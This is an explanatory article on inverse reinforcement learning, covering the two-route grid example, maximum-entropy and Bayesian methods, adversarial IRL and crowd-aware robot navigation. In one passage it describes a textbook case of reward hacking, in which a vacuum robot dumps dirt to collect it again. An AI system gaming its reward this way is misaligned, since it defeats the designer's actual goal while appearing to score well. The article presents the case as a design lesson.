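# Inferring Reward Functions from Human Demonstrations for Safe Robot Control

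## What is a reward function, and why infer one from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. In robotics, they are usually demonstrating a task, such as driving across a city. An algorithm uses a record of the demonstration to look for a reward function that would make sense of the person's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number. The robot then plans its own behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer supplies the reward function, and the machine learns by trial and error how to score well on it.

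A robot with a badly chosen reward function can do harm while working exactly as its designer specified. Inferring the reward function from demonstrations by people who do the task well may give a better one, though the inference can also go wrong.

### A robot on a grid

Most work on IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The two-route example is a toy case that illustrates these parts. A robot stands on a floor with two rows of five cells. It starts at the left end of the bottom row (S) and has to reach the right end (G). The cell halfway between them is wet (~). A wall separates the two rows everywhere except in the first and last columns.

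```
+---+---+---+---+---+
|                   |
+   +---+---+---+   +
| S       ~       G |
+---+---+---+---+---+
```

A robot that never doubles back therefore has two routes. The short one takes 4 steps and crosses the wet cell. The detour takes 6 steps, going up, along the top row and down again.

The state is whatever one needs to know about the present to predict the future. Here it is just the cell the robot occupies. How much a state has to contain depends on the job. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that position, orientation and velocity may be enough for a car in city traffic, while a racing car's engineers also need information about the tyres and suspension. An action on the grid is a step up, down, left or right. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for every state and action. In the two-route example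 every step succeeds, but on a slippery floor a step to the right might leave the robot where it was one time in ten. For a physical robot, the dynamics are usually equations of motion.

Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering the wet cell subtracts a further *w*. The total reward is then −4 − *w* for the short route and −6 for the detour. The demonstrator knows, at least roughly, how much they mind the wet floor, but the robot does not, so it has to infer *w*. The intended reward is the reward function with the demonstrator's own value of *w*, which captures the task they want done.

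A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. The value of a policy π from a state *s* is the total it earns on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

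Finding the best policy looks like a search through an enormous number of plans, but the mathematician Richard Bellman found a shortcut. The best achievable value in a state equals the reward of the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$$

One can start from any guess at *V*, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. When γ is below 1, the guesses converge on the only solution (reviewed in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The best policy then takes the action that maximises the right-hand side in each state. The two-route example uses γ = 1, and the totals stay finite because every trip ends at the goal.

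A reward function turns everything into a trade. However large *w* is, a big enough payoff elsewhere outweighs it, and there are some things, like hitting a pedestrian, that nobody wants a robot to trade at all. A constrained MDP deals with these by adding a second function, a cost *C* that is never negative, and a ceiling ε on its expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} C(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

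Suppose that entering the wet cell has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. With ε = 0.1, the robot may take the short route on up to one trip in ten. With ε = 0, it can never take the short route, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are all zero. This makes ε = 0 a hard constraint. A larger ε is also called a constraint, but it limits only the average cost, so the robot may still enter the wet cell on any particular trip.

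### Writing a reward by hand

For some tasks, the reward is easy to specify. In chess it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs given no other information about good play have become superhuman by playing against themselves. *BC-IRL: Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations* (2023) gives the harder example of cleaning a window. The reward has to cover how the robot grasps and moves the rag, and it has to favour wiping hard enough to remove the dirt but not hard enough to break the glass.

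The hard part of writing a reward function is usually deciding how much weight to give each aim. Most drivers could list what they care about, such as reaching their destination, keeping their distance and giving passengers a smooth ride, but few could say how many seconds of delay an extra metre of following distance is worth. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng argued for learning from an expert driver because it may be hard to write down exactly how these aims trade off. In practice, engineers guess the weights, watch what the robot does and adjust them, which often takes significant effort, according to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

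This complaint is much older than modern robotics. In a report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) described designers who tried one performance index after another (control theory's counterpart of a reward function) until the resulting system looked good. They quoted two engineers who admitted that the real criterion was their own judgement during this "cut-and-try" procedure. If the standard was a person's judgement of the behaviour, it makes some sense to infer the reward function from behaviour.

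Another danger is that the robot finds a way to score well that the designer never thought of. In a standard textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for every bit of dirt it picks up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and pick it up again. The optimisation works correctly, but the designer has rewarded picking up dirt when the goal was a clean floor.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

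With demonstrations but no reward function, a simpler option than IRL is to copy the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning does this by fitting a function, often a neural network, that predicts the person's action from the state, using the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. It involves no reward and no planning. Gammelli and colleagues call it attractive for its simplicity, effectiveness and broad applicability, but they also discuss its problems over several pages.

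A cloned policy can drift away from the demonstrated behavior. Its small errors put the robot in states slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where the policy has less data to go on, so its next error is likely to be larger. The builders of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, noticed this problem. Because a competent driver never strays far from the middle of the road, the demonstrations included no examples of how to get back.

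A well-known remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The robot acts on its own policy, the expert gives the correct action for each state the robot visited, and the robot trains again with these answers added to the data. This is effective, but the expert has to remain available and give correct actions for situations that only a bad driver would get into.

Suppose a person in the two-route example demonstrates only the short route. Behaviour cloning learns "go right" in four cells of the bottom row. If the robot starts in the top row, the cloned policy has no basis for choosing an action. A robot that has a reward function and knows where the walls are can calculate a path to the goal from every cell.

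Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with the example of a car that has to cross a city quickly. Cloning may teach the car to turn right at a certain junction, but that doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. An IRL method could instead learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs.

The general claim comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the first IRL algorithms in 2000. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they held that a reward function defines a task more succinctly, robustly and transferably than a policy does. On the grid, a policy needs an entry for each of the nine cells outside the goal, while the reward needs only two numbers, the penalty for each step and *w*. Those two numbers still define the task if the wall moves, though the policy may become useless.

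Inferring a reward function also helps when the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's. The best route for a person on foot may be a poor one for a robot on wheels, but the robot can use the person's inferred reward function to plan a route that suits its own dynamics. These benefits depend on inferring the right reward function, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The reward function was not succinct, with 360 million parameters, but it could score routes for journeys that nobody in the data had made, which is what matters for a route planner.

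However, IRL requires a lot of computation, because most methods have to solve the whole MDP again for each candidate reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express every task.

Suppose a guard robot may patrol a ring of rooms clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as it never changes direction. If the state records only the robot's current room, no reward function can express this rule. When both patrols earn the maximum reward, a step in either direction is optimal in every room, so a robot that goes back and forth between two rooms also earns the maximum. The designer has to add the robot's last direction to the state, and someone who infers rewards from demonstrations has to think of this before the inference starts.

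### From control theory to IRL

The question began in control theory, the branch of engineering that designs feedback systems such as autopilots. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) took up an inverse problem of this kind in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. A year later, Rudolf Kalman posed the version that later writers cite, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it completely for a narrow class of systems, with linear dynamics, a linear control law, a single control variable, measurable states and quadratic losses. A stable control law in this class is optimal for some index exactly when feedback does not amplify the effect of variations in the system's components at any frequency.

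Obermayer and Muckler applied Kalman's result to people. Their simplest case is a single error *x* that dies away by itself at a rate *a*, and a person who corrects it with a push of −*Kx*. Assume that the person minimises the sum over time of *Qx*² plus the square of the push. Then the push reveals the weight:

$$Q = K(K + 2a)$$

The more strongly someone corrects an error, the more they must care about it. Inverse reinforcement learning is based on this kind of inference, which predates the term by thirty-odd years.

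The results were poor for more complicated models of human operators. The inferred weights showed little consistency, and some were negative, which would mean that the person preferred larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler could not determine why from the data, which often included only one subject per condition. They suspected that the operators had responded to things the models left out, or had cared about something other than squared error. Either problem would lie in the assumptions behind the inference, so recording the same operators for longer would not have fixed it.

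Economists arrived at the same problem separately. They wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices over time, to predict how people would react to, say, a new tax. Russell (1998) knew of this work when he posed the problem for machine learning in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, which cites Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of firms' demand for labour.

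Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal in an MDP and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. They intended the work both for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for the scientific study of what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising.

### How choices depend on reward

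AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) stresses that inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are connected. This assumption is called the behavioural model. Ng and Russell used the simplest one, that the demonstrator acts optimally.

The assumption that demonstrators act optimally fits real people badly. An MDP generally has one best action in each state, so an optimal demonstrator does the same thing every time, but a person may walk through the wet cell on Monday and go round it on Tuesday. Both choices can be optimal only if the two routes have exactly the same value. Economists usually explain the variation by supposing that the person can see something the observer cannot, such as the good shoes they might have been wearing on Tuesday.

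In robotics the usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who tends towards better options without always taking the best. The probability that such a person follows a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, grows exponentially with its total reward *R*(τ):

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta R(\tau')}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the trajectories the person could have taken and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β approaches infinity the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. A trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is *e* to the power β times as likely, or about 2.7 times for β = 1 and 20 times for β = 3.

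In this form, the formula holds for deterministic dynamics like those of the grid. When outcomes are partly random, Gammelli and colleagues also multiply by the transition probabilities to avoid attributing luck to the person's choices.

The observer rarely knows β and often just picks a value, which determines how to interpret an odd choice. If a demonstrator takes two extra steps, using a large β means assuming they had a reason and searching for a reward that explains the steps, while using a small β leaves open that they may have made a mistake.

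## How is a reward calculated from demonstrations?

To test a candidate reward function, an IRL algorithm computes how someone with that reward would behave and compares that behavior with the demonstrations. Many candidates usually fit, and the main methods differ in how they choose among them and whether they allow for mistakes by the demonstrator.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell started with the easiest case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's entire policy π, and the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the state. Then π is optimal exactly when, in every state *s*, the demonstrator's action leads to states at least as valuable on average as those that any other action *a* leads to:

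$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The reward for being in *s* drops out because it is the same whichever action the person takes. The values on both sides still depend on the reward function, but in a simple way. Write *R* for the list of rewards in all the states and *V* for the list of their values. Let the matrix *P*<sub>π</sub> hold the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and *P*<sub>a</sub> those for someone who takes action *a* everywhere. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so *V* = *R* + γ*P*<sub>π</sub>*V*. Solving for *V* and substituting it into the inequality gives

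$$(P_{\pi} - P_{a})\,(I - \gamma P_{\pi})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The observer knows every term except *R*, so the expression is a list of linear inequalities in *R*, one for each state and action. A reward function makes the policy optimal if and only if it satisfies all of them.

In the two-route example, a perfect demonstrator who takes the detour must find −6 at least as good as −4 − *w*, so *w* is at least 2. One detour shows nothing more, and *w* could be 2.1 or 2,000. Seeing the whole policy would sometimes narrow the range. From the cell just to the right of S, pressing on through the wet cell gives a total reward of −3 − *w*, while turning back to take the detour gives −7. Someone who takes the detour from S but would press on from that cell must have a *w* between 2 and 4. But a person who takes the detour never visits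 that cell. In lecture slides on the method, Martin lists this among its problems, since observers typically see a few traces of behaviour and not the entire policy.

Another problem is that a reward of zero everywhere satisfies every inequality, since all policies are then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrator's actions from the alternatives. Let *Q*<sup>π</sup>(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards. Their linear programme is

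$$\max_{R}\; \sum_{s} \Big[ Q^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q^{\pi}(s, a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_{s} |R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and to a cap on the size of each reward. The bracket is the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next best one. Without the cap, one could make the margin as large as one liked by multiplying all the rewards by the same number. The last term is a penalty on size that pushes rewards to zero unless they help to explain the behaviour. As The Gradient explains, a larger λ gives a simpler reward function, though a large enough λ brings back the reward of zero everywhere.

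For the choice at S alone, with the penalty for each step fixed at 1, the margin is *w* − 2 and the programme maximises *w* − 2 − λ*w*. The solution is the largest *w* that the cap allows if λ is below 1, and *w* = 2, where the two routes tie, if λ is above 1. The demonstration only requires *w* to be at least 2, and the engineer's settings for λ and the cap determine which value is chosen.

Ng and Russell tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid world, where the agent travels from the bottom left corner to the top right and has a 30 per cent chance of moving in a random direction at each step. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, repeated the test on the policy of a trained agent and obtained a reward function close to the true one. Ng and Russell also tested the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get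 out of a valley. The car's position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states. For problems like this, they wrote the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions of the state and solved for the weights. They also gave a version that needs only a finite set of trajectories.

Unlike many later methods, the linear programme is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) revives it for this reason, arguing that non-convex methods are a poor fit where robustness and reproducibility are critical. The paper rewrites the problem so that CVXPY, a standard software package, can solve it directly.

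### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng instead wanted a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's own reward function, even if that function is never identified.

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, *R*(*s*) = θ · φ(*s*). The features φ might include being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car, and the weights θ are unknown. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it accumulates on average:

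$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \phi(s_t)\right], \qquad \text{value of } \pi = \theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The two features in the two-route example are the number of steps and the number of times the robot enters the wet cell. The short route has feature expectations (4, 1) and the detour has (6, 0). A person who takes the detour on 8 trips out of 10 has feature expectations (5.6, 0.2).

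Suppose the robot finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ<sub>E</sub>. Then for any weights θ of length 1 or less,

$$|\theta \cdot \mu(\pi) - \theta \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|\theta\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon$$

So the robot's loss is at most ε whichever weights the demonstrator really has. The algorithm searches for such a policy in a loop:

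1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

At the end, either a person looks through the policies and picks one, or the robot picks one at random, with fixed probabilities, at the start of each trip.

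Suppose the robot has only the two routes to choose from and starts with the short one. Subtracting the short route's (4, 1) from the demonstrator's (5.6, 0.2) gives (1.6, −0.8), so the weights in step 2 point in that direction. The detour is the best route under these weights. A mixture of 80 per cent detours and 20 per cent short trips now matches the demonstrator, and the loop stops. However, the weights reward the robot for each extra step, although the demonstrator dislikes steps. In a building with longer corridors, a robot using these weights would linger in the corridors. Abbeel and Ng warned that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward, and that the guarantee covers only the policy.

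Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also calculated a very conservative bound on how many demonstrations are enough. For 64 features, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations.

Their experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. In one, they divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square regions and gave a few of them random positive rewards. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. An agent that copied the expert in cells it had seen demonstrated and moved randomly elsewhere needed many more. Two other agents, which learned a single rule for each region, never did as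 well because no such rule could express the expert's policy.

Abbeel and Ng scored these agents by how much of the true reward they collected. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why this is better than comparing the learned reward with the true one. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the best policy, while changing the reward in a few states may produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, since a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task.

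The other experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car always drove faster than the traffic. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and kept to the right where possible, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The average value of the collision feature was 0.117 in the nasty demonstration and 0.133 for the policy learned from it. Nothing in the method favours good driving, so the car will drive dangerously if the algorithm successfully imitates dangerous demonstrations.

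Two of the driving styles show what inferring a reward adds to imitation. One driver went off the road on the right and returned to hit cars in the right-hand lane. Another stayed in the middle lane, ignored the other cars, and hit any that were in the way. Both had the same average for collisions, 0.06. Of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng published for each style, the collision weight was the largest for the first driver and the smallest, close to zero, for the second. The algorithm distinguished a driver who wanted to crash from one who did not care, although the theory gives no guarantee about the weights.

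### Maximum entropy

Matching features may not determine how often each route is taken. If the two-route grid had a third and a fourth route, many different mixtures of routes could have the same average number of steps and wet cells. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) chose among them using a principle from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. The principle selects the probability distribution that has the highest entropy among those that fit the data, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

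Let *f*(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and let *f̃* be their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to maximise the entropy −Σ *P*(τ) log *P*(τ), subject to two conditions: the probabilities add up to 1, and the expected features Σ *P*(τ) *f*(τ) equal *f̃*. Attach a multiplier η to the first condition and a list of multipliers θ to the second, then set the derivative with respect to each *P*(τ) to zero:

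$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \eta + \theta \cdot f(\tau) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

*Z*(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all trajectories. The multipliers are now the reward weights, and the formula is the same as for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, with β absorbed into θ. One can derive it either by assuming that people choose noisily or by assuming nothing beyond the average features.

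The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations and its gradient are

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, f(\tau)$$

The gradient is the demonstrated features minus the features the current weights predict. If the demonstrator enters wet cells less often than predicted, the algorithm lowers the reward for wet cells. It stops when the demonstrated and predicted features match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies too. With deterministic dynamics, the problem is also convex, so following the gradient leads to the best weights.

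Suppose a person in the two-route example takes the detour on 8 trips out of 10. An observer who assumed perfection would have to conclude that the routes tie and that *w* is exactly 2, and would conclude the same from 2 detours in 10. The maximum-entropy model uses the proportions. With β = 1 and a penalty of 1 for each step, the probability of a detour is

$$P(\text{detour}) = \frac{e^{-6}}{e^{-6} + e^{-4-w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w-2)}}$$

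Setting this to 0.8 gives *w* = 2 + log 4, or about 3.39. The gradient method moves towards this value in small steps, here each equal to the full gradient. At *w* = 2, the model predicts a wet trip half the time, but the person took one only 20 per cent of the time, so *w* rises by the difference, 0.3. The next values are 2.3, 2.53 and 2.70, and the steps shrink as the prediction approaches 20 per cent.

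On a real map there are far too many trajectories to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by sweeping through the states twice. The backward pass starts at the goal, where *Z* = 1, and works out for every other state the total weight of all the ways to finish from there:

$$Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, e^{R(s)}\, Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = \frac{Z_{s,a}}{Z_s}$$

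At S, with *w* = 3.39, going up has a weight of about 0.00248 and going right about 0.00062, so the probability of going up is again 80 per cent. The forward pass then starts with a probability of 1 at S and spreads it through the grid one step at a time, using these action probabilities and the dynamics. Summing each state's probability over the time steps gives its expected number of visits, and multiplying the visits by the features gives the prediction used in the gradient. The computation grows with the number of states and time steps, while the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length.

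Ziebart and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They used 22 features, covering properties such as road type, speed and turns. On average, the most likely route under the learned reward shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4 per cent for the fastest route, 75.3 per cent for a method that maximised a margin, and 77.7 per cent for the next-best method, so the advantage in predicting a single route was small. Unlike the margin method, the model also gives the probability of every route.

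Road networks are close to deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. Rawat and Rust explain that this makes the modelled person too fond of risk, because the entropy of a trajectory includes randomness from the world as well as from the person's choices.

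Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability, and another always gives −3. The gamble is worse on average, at −5. But the 2008 formula averages the exponentials of the rewards, so the gamble gets a weight of about 0.5 and the safe action gets e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05. The model then predicts that the person gambles 91 per cent of the time. Making the bad outcome worse hardly changes this prediction, because the good outcome alone contributes 0.5 to the gamble's weight. If people avoid the gamble, the model therefore cannot explain their choice by how bad the bad outcome is, which is a serious defect in a method for learning what people consider dangerous.

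Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey corrected this in 2010 by maximising causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices given what has happened so far. The result is a softened version of Bellman's equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

This version takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes and uses the exponential form only for the choice of action. In the example, gambling has a value of −5 and the alternative has a value of −3, so the predicted probability of gambling falls to 12 per cent. The two versions agree when the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting.

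*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called maximum causal entropy IRL the most popular formulation of IRL. Economists had reached almost the same equations in the 1980s by assuming that people choose optimally but see things the observer cannot. Both accounts predict the same choices, so choice data alone cannot show whether the person who walked through the wet cell was careless or had a reason the observer couldn't see, such as wearing old shoes.

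### A probability for every reward

All these methods return one reward function, or one policy, and give no hint of how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a probability distribution over reward functions instead. It starts from a prior, which expresses what the observer believes before seeing any behaviour, and Bayes' rule updates it:

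$$P(R \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(\text{demonstrations} \mid R)\; P(R)$$

On the grid, suppose the observer thinks at first that *w* is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 6. With β = 1, the formula for the probability of a detour gives these percentages:

| *w* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any demonstration | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
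| After one detour | 3 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| After 8 detours in 10 trips | 0 | 0 | 7 | 43 | 37 | 11 | 2 |

One detour makes low values of *w* less plausible but provides little evidence for choosing between 4 and 6. With only that detour as data, maximum likelihood would increase *w* without limit. Ten trips concentrate the probability on 3 and 4, and the two wet trips rule out the high values. A robot designed to maximize average reward can plan with the mean, about 3.6, while a more cautious robot would also use the spread.

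A table like this is possible only because there is one unknown with seven possible values. For reward functions with many unknowns, Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one possible reward function to another in small random steps. At each step, the method proposes a change, solves the MDP for the new reward, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new reward fits the prior and the demonstrations. In the long run, the share of steps it spends in any region of reward functions matches the probability of that region given the demonstrations.

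This is slow, because the algorithm may need to plan thousands of times. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by exploring possible values of *Q* and calculating the reward that belongs to each. Calculating *Q* from a reward function requires planning, but calculating the reward from *Q* only requires rearranging Bellman's equation.

Ng and Russell's programme also has a Bayesian interpretation. According to Rawat and Rust, it finds the single most probable reward function under a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero. The penalty on the size of rewards therefore amounts to an assumption about what people want.

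Ramachandran and Amir's model of the demonstrator differs from the maximum-entropy model, but the grid example does not show the difference because the robot has only one real choice there. Their demonstrator chooses one action at a time, with a probability that grows exponentially with the best total reward still available after that action. Ziebart and colleagues compared the models using three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action model splits the probability equally between the two roads at the first junction, so the separate path gets 50 per cent and the two that share a road get 25 per cent each. These percentages depend on the street layout and change on the way back from B to A, so an observer using this model could mistake an effect of the layout for a preference.

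### Neural networks and adversarial training

The methods so far require hand-chosen features, and most also require a known model of the dynamics and enough computing power to solve the MDP repeatedly. None of these is available for a robot arm with seven joints and a camera.

A neural network can easily replace the weighted sum of features. The gradient keeps its form, so training still raises the reward for demonstrated trajectories and lowers it for those predicted under the current reward. Finding the predicted trajectories is hard, however, when the forward and backward passes are impossible.

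Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, estimates them from samples. The robot acts on its current policy, and the algorithm weights the samples to correct for the difference between that policy and the one the current reward implies. Suppose the robot takes the detour on half its trips, but the current reward implies 80 per cent. Each detour then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each short trip 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times, so detours make up 80 per cent of the weighted sample. The method also saves time by improving the policy only a little between reward updates, instead of solving the whole planning problem each time, as Rawat and Rust describe.

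Adversarial methods compare the robot's behavior with the demonstrator's by training two networks against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, a discriminator *D* is trained to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the robot's. The robot's policy earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Neither network needs a model of the dynamics, because the robot can act and observe the results.

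GAIL can produce a good policy, but its discriminator makes a poor reward function. For each state-action pair, the optimal discriminator outputs the demonstrator's frequency divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and the robot's frequencies. Once the robot imitates perfectly, this output is one half everywhere, so a planner can't use it to compare actions. Before that, the output depends on how often the demonstrator and the robot reach each state, and therefore on the dynamics of the training environment.

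Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in a paper published in 2018, gives the discriminator a structure from which one can extract a reward:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + P(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here *P*(*a* | *s*) is the robot's policy, and *g* and *h* are neural networks. When training has succeeded and *D* is one half, e<sup>*f*</sup> must equal *P*(*a* | *s*), so *f* is the logarithm of the policy. In the causal-entropy model, this is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). With deterministic dynamics, it equals *R* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), which has the same form as *f*. So *g* can serve as the reward and *h* as the value, with *h* capturing whatever depends on the training environment.

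*g* is guaranteed to equal the true reward up to a constant only if the dynamics are deterministic and both *g* and the true reward depend on the state alone. If the reward may depend on the action, *g* and *h* can change in ways that offset each other and leave *f* the same.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had two of its legs disabled after training. The policy from GAIL failed completely. The ant using the reward from adversarial IRL retrained in its altered body and learned to crawl. The comparison favours adversarial IRL because only its ant was retrained, but GAIL provides no usable reward for retraining.

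### What current work uses

These methods have no single successor. Gammelli and colleagues describe today's robots as ranging from those with an explicit model for each stage of a pipeline to those that learn to map camera images and other inputs directly to actions. A robot that learns this direct mapping may never use an inferred reward function. IRL fits more naturally where a planner maximises a reward, as in Google Maps route recommendations.

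Much recent IRL research tries to avoid using a model of the dynamics while keeping the maximum-entropy likelihood. Rawat and Rust single out GLADIUS (Kang et al., 2025), which uses only recorded transitions to train one neural network to estimate *Q* and another to estimate the average value of the next state. The reward is the first network's output minus the discounted output of the second.

Kang and colleagues proved that GLADIUS converges to the right answer, provided that the networks are flexible enough to represent it and that the reward of one action in every state is already known. Such an action is easier to find in some tasks than in others. When Lee and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial IRL to people reading serialised fiction, they could assume that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from then on. For a car on a busy road, it is less obvious which action has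 a reward known in advance.

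## How well has this worked on robots that move among people and traffic?

Kim and Pineau (2016) pointed out in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the argument for inferring a driver's reward instead of writing it by hand also applies to robots that move among pedestrians.

Researchers have judged such robots by whether they move like people, whether they avoid collisions, and whether the people around them feel comfortable. A robot can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

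### Moving with the crowd

In a busy shopping mall, the shortest path may run straight into oncoming people. In *Learning to Navigate Through Crowded Environments*, Henry, Vollmer and colleagues (2010) used maximum-entropy IRL to teach a simulated robot when to leave that path and join a stream of people going its way. The reward depended on distance travelled, crowd density, and the direction and speed of nearby people relative to the robot.

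The original maximum-entropy method assumes that the demonstrator knows the features of every possible path in advance and that they don't change along the way. But a person walking through a mall doesn't know how crowded it is around the corner. Henry and colleagues therefore treated the walker as making a new plan at each moment of a demonstration. Their algorithm updates the crowd features in a small window around the walker and uses typical values everywhere else. It then compares the demonstrated and predicted features over only the next few steps, because the walker may change plans after that.

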